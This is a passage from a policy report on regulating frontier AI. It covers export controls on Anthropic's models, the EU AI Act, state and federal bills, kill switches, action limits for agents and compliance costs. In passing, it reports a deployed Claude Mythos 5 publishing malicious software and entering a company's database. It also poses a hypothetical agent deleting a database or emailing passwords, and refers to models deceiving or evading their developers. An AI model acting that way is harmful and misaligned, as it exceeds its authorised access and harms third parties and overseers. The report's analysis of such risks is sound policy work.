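| Export controls, June 12 to 30 | Required a licence for foreign nationals' access to two models | No |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June 26 to July 9 | Asked OpenAI to release first to approved partners | Yes, at the risk of a similar letter |
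| Framework, August | Set terms for voluntary review | Yes |
| Accord, September 29 | Agreed on audits and internal controls | Yes |

Supporters of this approach can point out that only one of the six steps was compulsory, and that this step ended within three weeks. The formal process for a major federal rule can take eight months, while GPT-5.5 caught up with Mythos in about one month. Rules drafted in April would have been out of date before they took effect. Officials could instead react to each model, ask for a specific repair and lift the restriction once they had it. There are also good reasons to keep some details secret. A published hacking threshold would help a developer score just below it, and foreign intelligence services could learn from it which abilities worry the NSA.

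Frazier and Rozenshtein also argue for voluntary review on the grounds that, if the government has no orderly process when a serious AI attack comes, it will improvise one under political pressure and probably go too far. But they wrote this in May with the draft order's mild process in mind, and the June 12 letter looks more like the improvisation they feared.

Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. The paper was published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump. OpenAI accepted restrictions it disliked two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, made the threat fairly explicit. When a congressman asked him how the government could make the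 next developer come forward, he answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's voluntary path (S&P Global, 2026).

Such a system lacks the protections that a licensing statute would normally include. Developers can't read the threshold in advance, Lutnick gave Anthropic no detailed reasons, and no independent body hears appeals. Conner warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a new model, or hold back a company that had offended him. This worry is plausible because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" a few months earlier, and the two were in court over it. Conner still accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

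The critics are right to describe what happened in June as licensing. For 18 days, Anthropic needed a licence in the ordinary sense of the word, and OpenAI risked the same treatment if it refused the government's request. CAISI's testing fits the description less well, because it began in 2024 and the agreements themselves give nobody the power to stop a release. It is also harder to show that licensing continued after July 9, when both restrictions had ended. One dispute with a company the administration already distrusted is not enough to show how officials would treat a developer they liked.

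### Enforcement, innovation and accountability

The export controls were very easy to enforce. A single letter was enough to get a widely available model taken offline in an evening, because Anthropic hosted the model and feared prosecution. The controls also covered internal deployment, which most AI laws barely address, but they restricted employees by nationality instead of risk. An American employee could still have used Mythos 5 for the company's most dangerous experiment, while a Canadian colleague could not have used it even for harmless tasks such as correcting a typing error.

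These measures applied only to the company that received the letter. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 stayed available throughout, and in Anthropic's tests they could do what the Amazon researchers had made Fable 5 do. Nobody has published evidence that the withdrawal prevented an attack. Because a prevented attack leaves no evidence, the case can't settle whether withdrawing a model makes people safer. It also provides no evidence about action limits, because none of the measures restricted what an agent could do once it was running.

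The restrictions kept models from Anthropic's customers for 18 days and from most of OpenAI's for 13, a modest direct setback to innovation. Some of those customers were cyber defenders, and Axios reports that allied countries lost cyber capabilities when Mythos 5 became unavailable. The new classifier also gave programmers more false alarms. Uncertainty may do more harm to innovation, because a developer that can't tell what the rules require has to guess when it will be able to sell a model. Axios' *Scoop: Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that both companies asked for a settled process. Anthropic's statement of June 12 even supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a law made the process transparent and fair.

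Accountability was weak throughout the case. On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, including what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, and who would decide when access could return (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). A month later, Kessler told a House committee that no other departments had formally reviewed the letter, and that none needed to. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

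In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, says oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". A statute would also help with a problem that publication alone can't solve, which is that a developer has a strong reason not to sue an official whose goodwill it needs to get its product back. Anthropic called the June order a misunderstanding and said it fell short of a fair process, but it negotiated with Lutnick while another company went to court.

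## How do laws and bills combine the instruments, and can they be enforced?

The Commerce Department used export rules against Anthropic because no US statute gave it clearer authority over frontier models. The European Union has such a statute, the AI Act, and California, New York and Illinois have passed narrower laws. By early December 2026, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills, and Anthropic had circulated its own draft. All these texts rely on evaluation or disclosure, but they differ in who checks the developer's work and who can stop a release.

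| Text | What developers must do | Who checks | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Test the largest models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but developers need no approval in advance |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and report incidents | State officials | The law has no approval step |
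| New York and Illinois laws (enacted) | Much the same as in California | State officials | The laws have no approval step |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Get approval before release | Independent organisations | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Meet safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary |
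| Revised FRONTIER Act (bill) | Undergo evaluation, without binding federal standards | Independent organisations | The government |
| Anthropic's draft | Undergo periodic evaluation | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | The government, if a catastrophe is imminent |

### The EU AI Act

The Act has separate rules for models and for systems. The developer of a general-purpose model must document it and give the companies that build on it the information they need. If the compute used to train the model exceeded the Act's threshold, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

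These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them followed a year later. The AI Office can now demand documents and test models itself, and the Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act therefore combines evaluation with deployment restrictions. It doesn't require a licence for general-purpose models, so a developer can release one without official approval.

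The Act bans a few uses of AI systems and places its heaviest remaining duties on "high-risk" systems. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a system is high-risk if it is part of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or if its maker intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Most agents count as AI systems, but they aren't necessarily high-risk. The insurer's maintenance agent probably isn't, even though it could take down the claims system. An agent that set prices for life or health insurance would be high-risk, because the Act lists that use.

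High-risk systems will need risk management, automatic logs and human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, they now start on August 2, 2028.

### Why does the Act fit agents poorly?

Lawmakers designed the Act before agents were widely used. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that each company in the chain has a distinct role. The maintenance agent fits none of these assumptions well, because it gains new tools, its model changes, and the software firm and the insurer both decide what it may do.

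They also find that the Act's measures of performance (accuracy, consistency and robustness) are a poor fit for agents. Accuracy makes sense for a system that labels X-rays, because each image has a right answer. The maintenance agent might repair 99 faults out of 100 and delete a database on the last one. It would be 99% accurate, the same as an agent that failed once and asked for help.

A second group of problems concerns the institutions that apply the Act. It leaves much of the detail to technical standards and to a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry's role in writing the standards and providers' discretion in applying them could weaken the limits on agents. An advantage of the code is that it requires extensive measures against misuse, which the Act itself covers only lightly. But a developer can decline to sign the code,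 as Meta did in 2025, and try to show compliance with the Act in another way.

Enforcement is divided between the AI Office and national market surveillance authorities, which also check ordinary products. Suppose the maintenance agent, while working for insurers in three countries, emails passwords to strangers. The AI Office supervises the frontier developer, and national authorities supervise the software firm and the insurers. Until it is known whether the model or its tools caused the leak, it is unclear which authority should lead. Gardhouse and colleagues expect agents to make these questions harder and to delay intervention. They also write that supervising agents takes deep technical expertise, which governments struggle to pay for, and that occasional checks are badly suited to systems that act continuously.

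Most of this criticism is convincing, though it applies more to the rules for systems than to those for models. The AI Office can at least test a frontier model and order changes, which no US agency has clear authority to do. The postponement gives the EU time to write standards that account for agents before the high-risk rules apply. Until then, the Act will require very little human oversight of agents.

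### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, each developer must publish a framework, and update it every year, that covers independent assessments, internal governance, the security of unreleased weights and its response to incidents. Before releasing a new model, it must also publish a report that includes the results of its catastrophic risk assessments.

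Developers write their own frameworks but can face penalties for breaking them. If a developer's framework promised that its internal agents would upload nothing to a public website without a person's approval, California's attorney general could enforce that promise, even though the law itself doesn't contain that action limit. The developer could remove the promise in a later version if it published the change and its reasons.

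*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Lawmakers who act early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence lawmakers lack. It lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose what they do, and gives officials some means of checking.

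Checking is the weaker half of California's law. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. But the law defines these incidents narrowly. Most of the categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the remaining one covers a model that deceives its own developer. When Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software and got into a real company's database, nobody was hurt, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. One of the year's most informative accidents could therefore fall outside the reporting rule. The 15-day deadline also starts only when the incident is discovered, so it would not have helped with the January incident that Anthropic overlooked for months.

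Singer and colleagues say that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want it to strengthen its outside evaluation system and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Widening the definition of an incident to cover any unauthorised access to a third party's computers would be an easy first step.

New York and Illinois have followed California's model. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair defence of the laws as a first step, but none of them includes an approval step at which the state could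 reject a new model that its developer has disclosed to be dangerous.

California may soon go further. The proposed Assure Act would place third-party auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). The auditors could find incidents that a company's own staff had missed or preferred not to report.

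### Three bills in Congress

Federal bills have quickly become stricter. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to a question-and-answer document from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), large developers would have to publish and follow plans, and private "independent verification organizations" licensed by CAISI would assess them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's provisions for frontier models closely tracked the state laws.

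Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, appeared in July. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the bill would require anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to report on the model and on incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months would also have to publish a framework and undergo an independent audit every year. The spending test is useful because a developer that trains powerful models with less computation may still spend billions. But a small group that made a dangerous model cheaply would escape the audit.

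The July version of the bill would have replaced state law with federal law in some areas. In a release from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters praised the bill for setting uniform standards in place of fifty different ones. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer texts. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which is a marked change from the summer.

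Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to the Targeted News Service. It is a licensing bill for advanced models. Hashim and colleagues describe it as making the Trump administration's existing approach official. The comparison is helpful but slightly too generous to that approach, since a statute would apply to every developer above the threshold, regardless of the president's preferences.

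The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. It contains no binding federal safety standards, yet the government could block a model. The lack of standards might make the act adaptable, but a developer would have trouble predicting what would get its model blocked, and a court might have trouble deciding whether the government had acted fairly.

The SAFE AI Act is the most demanding, and the only one with sponsors from both parties. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the bill would also include civil penalties and describes it as "a floor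 – not a ceiling" for the states.

Testing before internal use would close the largest gap in MONITOR, whose approval rule takes effect at release. Government evaluators would also be more independent than auditors the developer pays, though an official who spends two years in a company's office may start to see its problems as the company does.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately. If the length of tasks that agents can finish kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold in those 18 months. Hiring evaluators and writing standards takes time, but Congress could shorten the wait by making the existing CAISI agreements compulsory at once and adding the standards later.

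None of these bills is close to becoming law. Any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

### Proposals from outside Congress

Anthropic's draft would give the government a much narrower power. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department. The draft would also override some state laws.

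An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft reflects sensible policies that the company has promoted since June. The draft would have made the June order harder to issue because, on Anthropic's evidence, the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards that prompted the order posed far less than a $1 billion risk. Critics object to making such orders harder to issue. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports complaints that the draft lets technology firms decide how many deaths are acceptable.

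The complaint about the death threshold is unfair, because any threshold has to be a number and California uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk. The word "imminent" deserves more criticism. AISI's tests showed that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over a hardened network, but no test can show that a criminal will use the model to do so next week. If officials had to prove that harm was imminent, they might be unable to act until an attack had begun.

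In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published a statement that goes much further than any of the bills. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The statement does not specify who would decide whether these conditions had been met, which would be the central question for any licensing authority applying it.

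### Does any of these texts limit action sequences?

Osogami proposes a maximum number of actions that an agent may take without a human. Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 sets such a limit, and Hashim and colleagues mention none in the federal bills.

The EU Act comes closest in its rules on human oversight. High-risk systems must be designed so that people can monitor, override and stop them. Someone can then step in, but the system can still take a thousand actions if nobody does. Gardhouse and colleagues consider these rules ill-suited to agents meant to work largely without people.

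The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces in a crowd. In most cases, the organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule limits a particular kind of action rather than the number of actions in a row. A legislator could write a similar rule for agents that install software on critical servers, requiring a set number of people to approve each installation beforehand.

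Hashim and colleagues report that under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. They conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. It could presumably also set an autonomy limit, such as requiring human approval before an internal agent starts a training run. But this power covers only frontier developers, so the small software firm and the insurer could still let their maintenance agent run all night.

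### Are the penalties large enough?

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The June federal draft set penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

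For a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $1.2 billion in the EU and $1 million in California, which the company takes in every 13 minutes. Suppose the developer could make an extra $50 million by skipping a required test and releasing a month early. Under the EU's maximum, it would lose money on average if the chance of being caught and fined in full were above about 4%. Under California's, it would still profit from skipping the test even if it were certain to be fined.

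Besides fines, a company that broke its published framework would face bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits, and several violations could each bring a penalty. But for fines to matter by themselves, a state would have to link them to revenue, as the EU does. A flat $1 million fine, however, could close the small software firm. That is a good reason for California to exempt small companies, but it means SB 53 doesn't cover the firm that decided what the maintenance agent may do.

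### Could a regulator detect a breach and stop it?

The size of a fine matters little if nobody notices the breach. What officials would need to see is different for each instrument.

| Instrument | What the regulator must see | How a breach comes to light | What is hardest to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment evaluation | The model, the full results and the transcripts | Officials repeat some tests, or an employee reports the company | Foreign developers that refuse access |
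| Licensing | Which models exist, including internal ones | The public sees an unapproved release; only insiders see unapproved internal use | Weights that someone publishes abroad |
| Deployment restriction | Who uses the system and for what | Customer records, complaints and inspections | Downloaded copies and users with false identities |
| Action limit | The deployer's settings and logs | Audits of the logs and planted test requests | Agents that people run privately or from another country |

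A company can meet a duty to evaluate its models with a poor evaluation. Officials can see that a company has published no report, but they can't tell from a published report whether it left out its worst result. To check, they need to rerun some of the tests, which takes access to the model and people who know how to draw out its abilities. The EU's AI Office has the legal power to do this. Under SB 53, the state mostly reads what companies send it. The regulator can manage with a fairly small staff because there are few frontier developers. Placing 20 evaluators in each of six companies would take 120 people, though they would be expensive and hard to recruit.

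Licensing is the easiest rule to enforce against a public release. A company can't secretly sell a new frontier model to millions of people, so the regulator would know about a breach within hours. Internal use is far harder to detect. Officials could spot a training run from large chip purchases or unusual electricity use, but to learn what the company does with the finished model, they would need evaluators in the building or an employee willing to talk. Whistleblower protections, which the state laws include, may therefore help enforcement as much as hiring more inspectors would.

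Deployment restrictions can work fastest, as the June letter showed, but only while the developer can still switch the model off. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The shutdown requirement is sensible, but it wouldn't work on copies of published weights.

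Bans on particular uses are slower to enforce. If 20,000 companies ran agents and a pair of inspectors could visit 40 companies a year, visiting each company once every five years would take 200 inspectors, which is affordable. But an agent that changed once a month would change 60 times between visits, so inspectors would also have to rely on complaints and incident reports to decide where to go first.

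For an action limit, the regulator can only check that the deployer's own software enforces it. An inspector could do this for the maintenance agent in an afternoon by submitting a bug report that requires an update to the claims server, watching whether the agent stops for approval, and checking past logs for the same pause. This takes less expertise than testing a frontier model for hidden abilities, but there are far more agents to check than frontier models.

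The inspector would need a legal right to see the logs. The EU Act will provide part of this by requiring deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Extending that duty to any agent that can take irreversible actions would be a modest change, and it would make action limits enforceable in a way they currently aren't.

### Can a country regulate models that it doesn't build?

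The EU AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. It also covers systems abroad if people use their output in the EU. This gives the Commission influence over companies that want European customers, but much less over a developer with no European office or revenue whose open-weight model people in Europe can download.

Britain has debated the problem most openly, because it has a respected testing institute but no frontier AI law. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which identifies ten gaps in the country's framework. Three concern evaluation: the government has no legal right to test models, nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims, and developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before release. Three more concern control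 over models: rules for training and internal deployment are weak, there is no power to halt a model, and there are too few safeguards before an irreversible release of weights. The others are the lack of agreed definitions of unacceptable harm, the lack of compulsory incident reports, and inadequate provision for liability and for whistleblowers.

AISI has tested leading models before release because the companies agreed to it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a law because this voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to the next model, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about a risk.

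The committee also recognises the limits of a British law, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. It recommends combining targeted rules, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

In early December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing in a BBC interview. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his argument that if Britain acted alone, it could lose access to models developed overseas, including those it needs to defend itself against other AI systems. The day before, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, Blaise Metreweli, had called for independent researchers to get access to advanced models, including open-weight ones, before release.

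Reynolds's worry has some basis. Meta kept some of its models out of the EU in 2024, citing uncertainty about regulation, and Britain is a smaller market. But the burden of a testing law depends on what it requires. The leading American companies already give AISI early access, so a duty to continue would change little for them. A power to delay a release by six months might well lead some of them to launch elsewhere first. Britain could reduce the burden further by accepting tests that CAISI had already carried out and adding only those it considered missing.

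A shortage of staff may limit enforcement more than jurisdiction does. Metreweli contrasted AISI's annual budget of £80 million with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion, according to Business Quarter. The comparison exaggerates the mismatch, because most of that money presumably goes on chips, buildings and ordinary products that AISI doesn't have to test. Still, if AISI became a regulator with ten gaps to fill, it would need inspectors and lawyers as well as researchers, and it would have to compete for researchers with the companies it supervised.

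The government hopes to agree on common safeguards during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has kept open the option of introducing protections before those talks end. Rules for deployers would be the easiest to introduce early, because Reynolds's objection hardly applies to them. A British insurer can't move its claims server out of reach of British law as easily as an American developer can withhold a model. Parliament could require human approval before any agent changes such a server, and the rule would apply whether the model was American, Chinese or downloaded for free.

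## How does each instrument affect innovation and competition?

Regulation can slow innovation in four ways. Firms spend money on compliance, wait for decisions, and drop projects before they start, and smaller firms lose ground to larger rivals that can bear these burdens more easily. The four instruments place these burdens on different people.

| Instrument | Who pays most | Main cost | Who gains an advantage |
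|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment evaluation | Developers | Staff and computing time for tests | Developers that already have testing teams |
| Licensing | Developers | The tests, plus the wait for a decision | Developers that can afford to wait |
| Deployment restriction | Customers who lose access, and the developer that loses their business | Work that stops, and products nobody builds on a model that might disappear | Approved customers and rival developers |
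| Action limit | Deployers and their users | Interrupted work and reviewers' time | Deployers with staff on call at night |

Action limits slow work down, and the delay is easy to overlook because it never appears in a compliance budget. Suppose the insurer's maintenance agent has a job of 1,000 actions, takes one every five seconds, and waits ten minutes for each approval. Without interruptions it would finish in 83 minutes. A 12-action limit would stop it 83 times and stretch the job to about 15 hours. Stopping only for irreversible actions, about eight times, would keep the job under three hours. A large insurer could shorten the waits by paying engineers to work nights, but a small one may not be able to afford that.

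### What does compliance cost?

Estimates of the cost of complying with the EU AI Act differ widely. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites figures of up to €400,000 for some systems and up to 17% of development costs. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) puts the theoretical maximum at about €10,000 for a company that provides a high-risk system and follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. It notes that no reliable calculations existed because most of the Act had not yet taken effect.

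Much of the gap probably depends on what a company already has in place. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) cites the Commission's original impact assessment, which put the cost of a quality management system (a company's procedures for testing, documenting and correcting its products) at roughly €330,000. A medical device maker already has one. If the small software firm had annual revenue of €2 million, building one from nothing would cost about a sixth of that. The German AI Association (2026) complains of disproportionate burdens on start-ups and small companies. It represents the industry, but these figures make its complaint plausible. The software firm's maintenance agent probably isn't high-risk, though, so the firm would avoid most of this cost.

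For frontier developers, the cost of testing and documentation looks small. The Future Society estimated that compliance would cost about €0.8 million for a model that cost €61 million to build, or 1.34% of the investment. For a €2 billion model, it would cost about €1.4 million, or 0.07%. Compliance costs rise much more slowly than investment, which is why fixed costs favour large firms.

The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, and its percentages look low partly because it counted the full price of chips that a developer can reuse. But even if it underestimated compliance costs tenfold, the €2 billion developer would spend less than 1% on compliance. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports projections that a frontier model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027, so the price of computing will exclude most companies from the frontier long before the price of testing does.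 A full licence of the kind *Certified Safe* proposes would cost more than these tests because it adds inspections, tighter security and a wait.

California has official estimates for a different set of rules, which cover automated decisions, privacy risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) reports that the state's privacy agency halved the projected ten-year cost, from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, by narrowing the rules. Only part of that cost comes from regulating AI. Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) gives first-year costs of about $3.4 billion for the earlier draft, of which cybersecurity audits account for $2.0 billion and automated decisions for $835 million.

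Rinehart suspects that official figures are too low. He asked three chatbots to estimate the hours as if they were compliance officers, and most of their answers were higher. This is weak evidence because the chatbots had no records of real compliance work to draw on. He also cites a 2018 review by the US Government Accountability Office that found large errors in both directions, with one official paperwork estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

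Regulators can ease the burden on small firms by giving them more time to comply. Under California's rules, businesses with revenue above $100 million face their first audit deadline in April 2028, and those below $50 million have until April 2030, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The later deadline only postpones the cost. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) argues that software will have to take over much of the checking, because human experts can't keep up with systems that change constantly. This could help small firms most, since they could buy the software instead of hiring a compliance department, but the approach is still a research agenda.

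### What does a 30-day review cost?

Trump's executive order provides for reviews of up to 30 days. The effect of a 30-day review depends on how often a developer releases models and whether it can work on the next one while it waits.

| | Releases every three months | Releases once a year |
|---|---|---|
| Days under review each year, if work continues during reviews | 120 (33% of the year) | 30 (8%) |
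| Time between releases, if work stops during reviews | 121 days instead of 91 | 395 days instead of 365 |
| Releases a year, if work stops during reviews | 3.0 instead of 4 | 0.92 instead of 1 |
| Loss of output, if work stops during reviews | 25% | 8% |

If work stops, the developer with quarterly releases loses three times as large a share of its output as the other developer. If work continues, both keep their usual pace and every model arrives a month late. Customers then lose about the same amount from either developer, because delaying four small improvements by a month each loses roughly as much value as delaying one large improvement by a month.

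A large developer can have one team build the next model while another answers the reviewers' questions. At a start-up, the same 20 people may do both. A 30-day rule can therefore reduce the start-up's output by a quarter while barely affecting the large developer's.

The delay hurts a developer more when it has competitors. If a rival usually catches up within three months, a 30-day delay takes up a third of the developer's lead. The developer keeps its lead if the rival has to wait too, but the rival can decline a voluntary review. Open-weight developers are exempt from the US review, so the delay falls on the companies that cooperate.

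### Evidence from medical devices, crops and privacy law

The best measured evidence on approval delay comes from US medical devices. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first device of its kind spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in approval than the devices that followed it, which implies about 28 months for pioneers and 21 for followers. Stern estimated that a delay of this length costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Small firms were less likely to be pioneers, which is consistent with delay being a greater burden on firms with less money.

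The delay had little to do with how novel the technology was, and it shrank when the regulator published objective guidelines. This finding probably applies to AI better than the number of months does. A regulator that has never written a test for, say, an agent that runs a laboratory will take longer to review the first one, and the next developer will benefit from the test it writes. Licensing could then disadvantage the leading developers, who would repeatedly go first, and favour rivals a few months behind.

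Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied some established types of medical device before and after the FDA relaxed its review of them, and compared them with similar types whose rules stayed the same. When devices such as soft contact lenses moved from the strictest class to the middle one, patent filings and submissions to the FDA rose by 140% to 315% and the number of new entrants rose by 600%. Innovation increased most among small and inexperienced firms. Serious accidents did not rise significantly. In an earlier survey that Rogers cites, the average cost was $75 million for the strictest review and $24 million for the middle one.

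Moving devices from the middle regulatory class to the lightest had smaller effects on innovation, but the prices of medical procedures that used them fell by 32%, and serious accidents declined. Rogers argues that accidents declined because these devices lost a legal defence that came with regulatory clearance, so their makers had more to fear from lawsuits. The decline was mostly in devices made by larger firms, which can't easily escape a large claim through bankruptcy.

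These impressive results show that strict review can suppress a great deal of useful work. But they apply to products that doctors had used for years and that the FDA had judged suitable for lighter rules. Rogers warns that relaxing review early, while people are still discovering how a product fails, can increase risk. Frontier models are at that early stage, and they could cause more damage than a lawsuit could recover from their developers. The study supports lifting a licensing requirement from a narrow, well-understood system, such as an acne-prescribing tool with several years of clean records, but it gives little reason to release the successor to GPT-6.2 Astra without review.

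*The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes another way that delay discourages investment. In the economic model it presents, a patent's term starts when the company files it, so a longer assessment leaves less time to sell the device without competition. In the model, three extra years of protection would raise development effort for the riskiest devices by about 13%. That figure doesn't apply to AI, where developers depend more on a short technical lead than on patents, but a review uses up that lead in the same way.

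The effect of regulation that is hardest to observe is the projects that never start. *Risk-appropriate regulations for gene-editing technologies* cites research on genetically modified crops that found companies suspend further investment when decisions take more than six years. New food products that took 12 to 18 months to approve generally still gave companies a return of 16% to 26%, around their usual target of 15% to 25%. The AI reviews now under discussion would last weeks or months. However, a food company can still sell the same ingredient in ten years, while a frontier model may be out of date within one, so an 18-month wait would be ruinous for a model.

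Evidence on how far rules favour large firms comes mainly from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026) cites a 61-country study in which companies heavily exposed to EU markets lost an average of 8% of profits and 2% of sales after the law took effect. Small technology firms suffered more, while large IT service providers showed no significant decline. The GDPR applies to almost anyone who handles personal data, so its effects are better evidence about broad rules on deployers than about a licence for a few frontier developers.

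### Should rules attach to models, uses or companies?

Lawmakers have to choose what triggers a rule, which could be a property of the model (such as training compute), a particular use of AI, or the size of the developer.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that regulation should target companies. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Like Osogami, they doubt that training compute is still a reliable threshold. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding in 2024 but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Companies could also dispute whether training compute includes the computation used to produce artificial training data, and when an altered model counts as a new one.

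A rule that applies to companies avoids some of these disputes. It could require a large developer to report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found in its models, however it named or divided them. It could also cover dangers that aren't tied to a single model, such as an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems. Start-ups would be exempt automatically, and officials could concentrate on perhaps five to ten American firms.

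Ball and Ramakrishnan oppose rules on uses mainly because such rules burden far more people. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected access to jobs, insurance and other services. It defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment to post a job advertisement on social media. They add that users can do little about a model that learned during training to deceive people.

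Rinehart's figures show how much the burden can differ. California's draft rules on risk assessments would have required 120 hours of work in the first year from each of 13,082 to 52,326 businesses, a total of 1.6 to 6.3 million hours. A federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have taken an estimated 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. In the EU, the Commission calculated that a duty to train staff in the use of AI cost each company only about €1,000 a year, but €223 million a year across all 222,750 companies. Replacing that duty was the largest single saving in the Commission's proposed changes to the AI Act.

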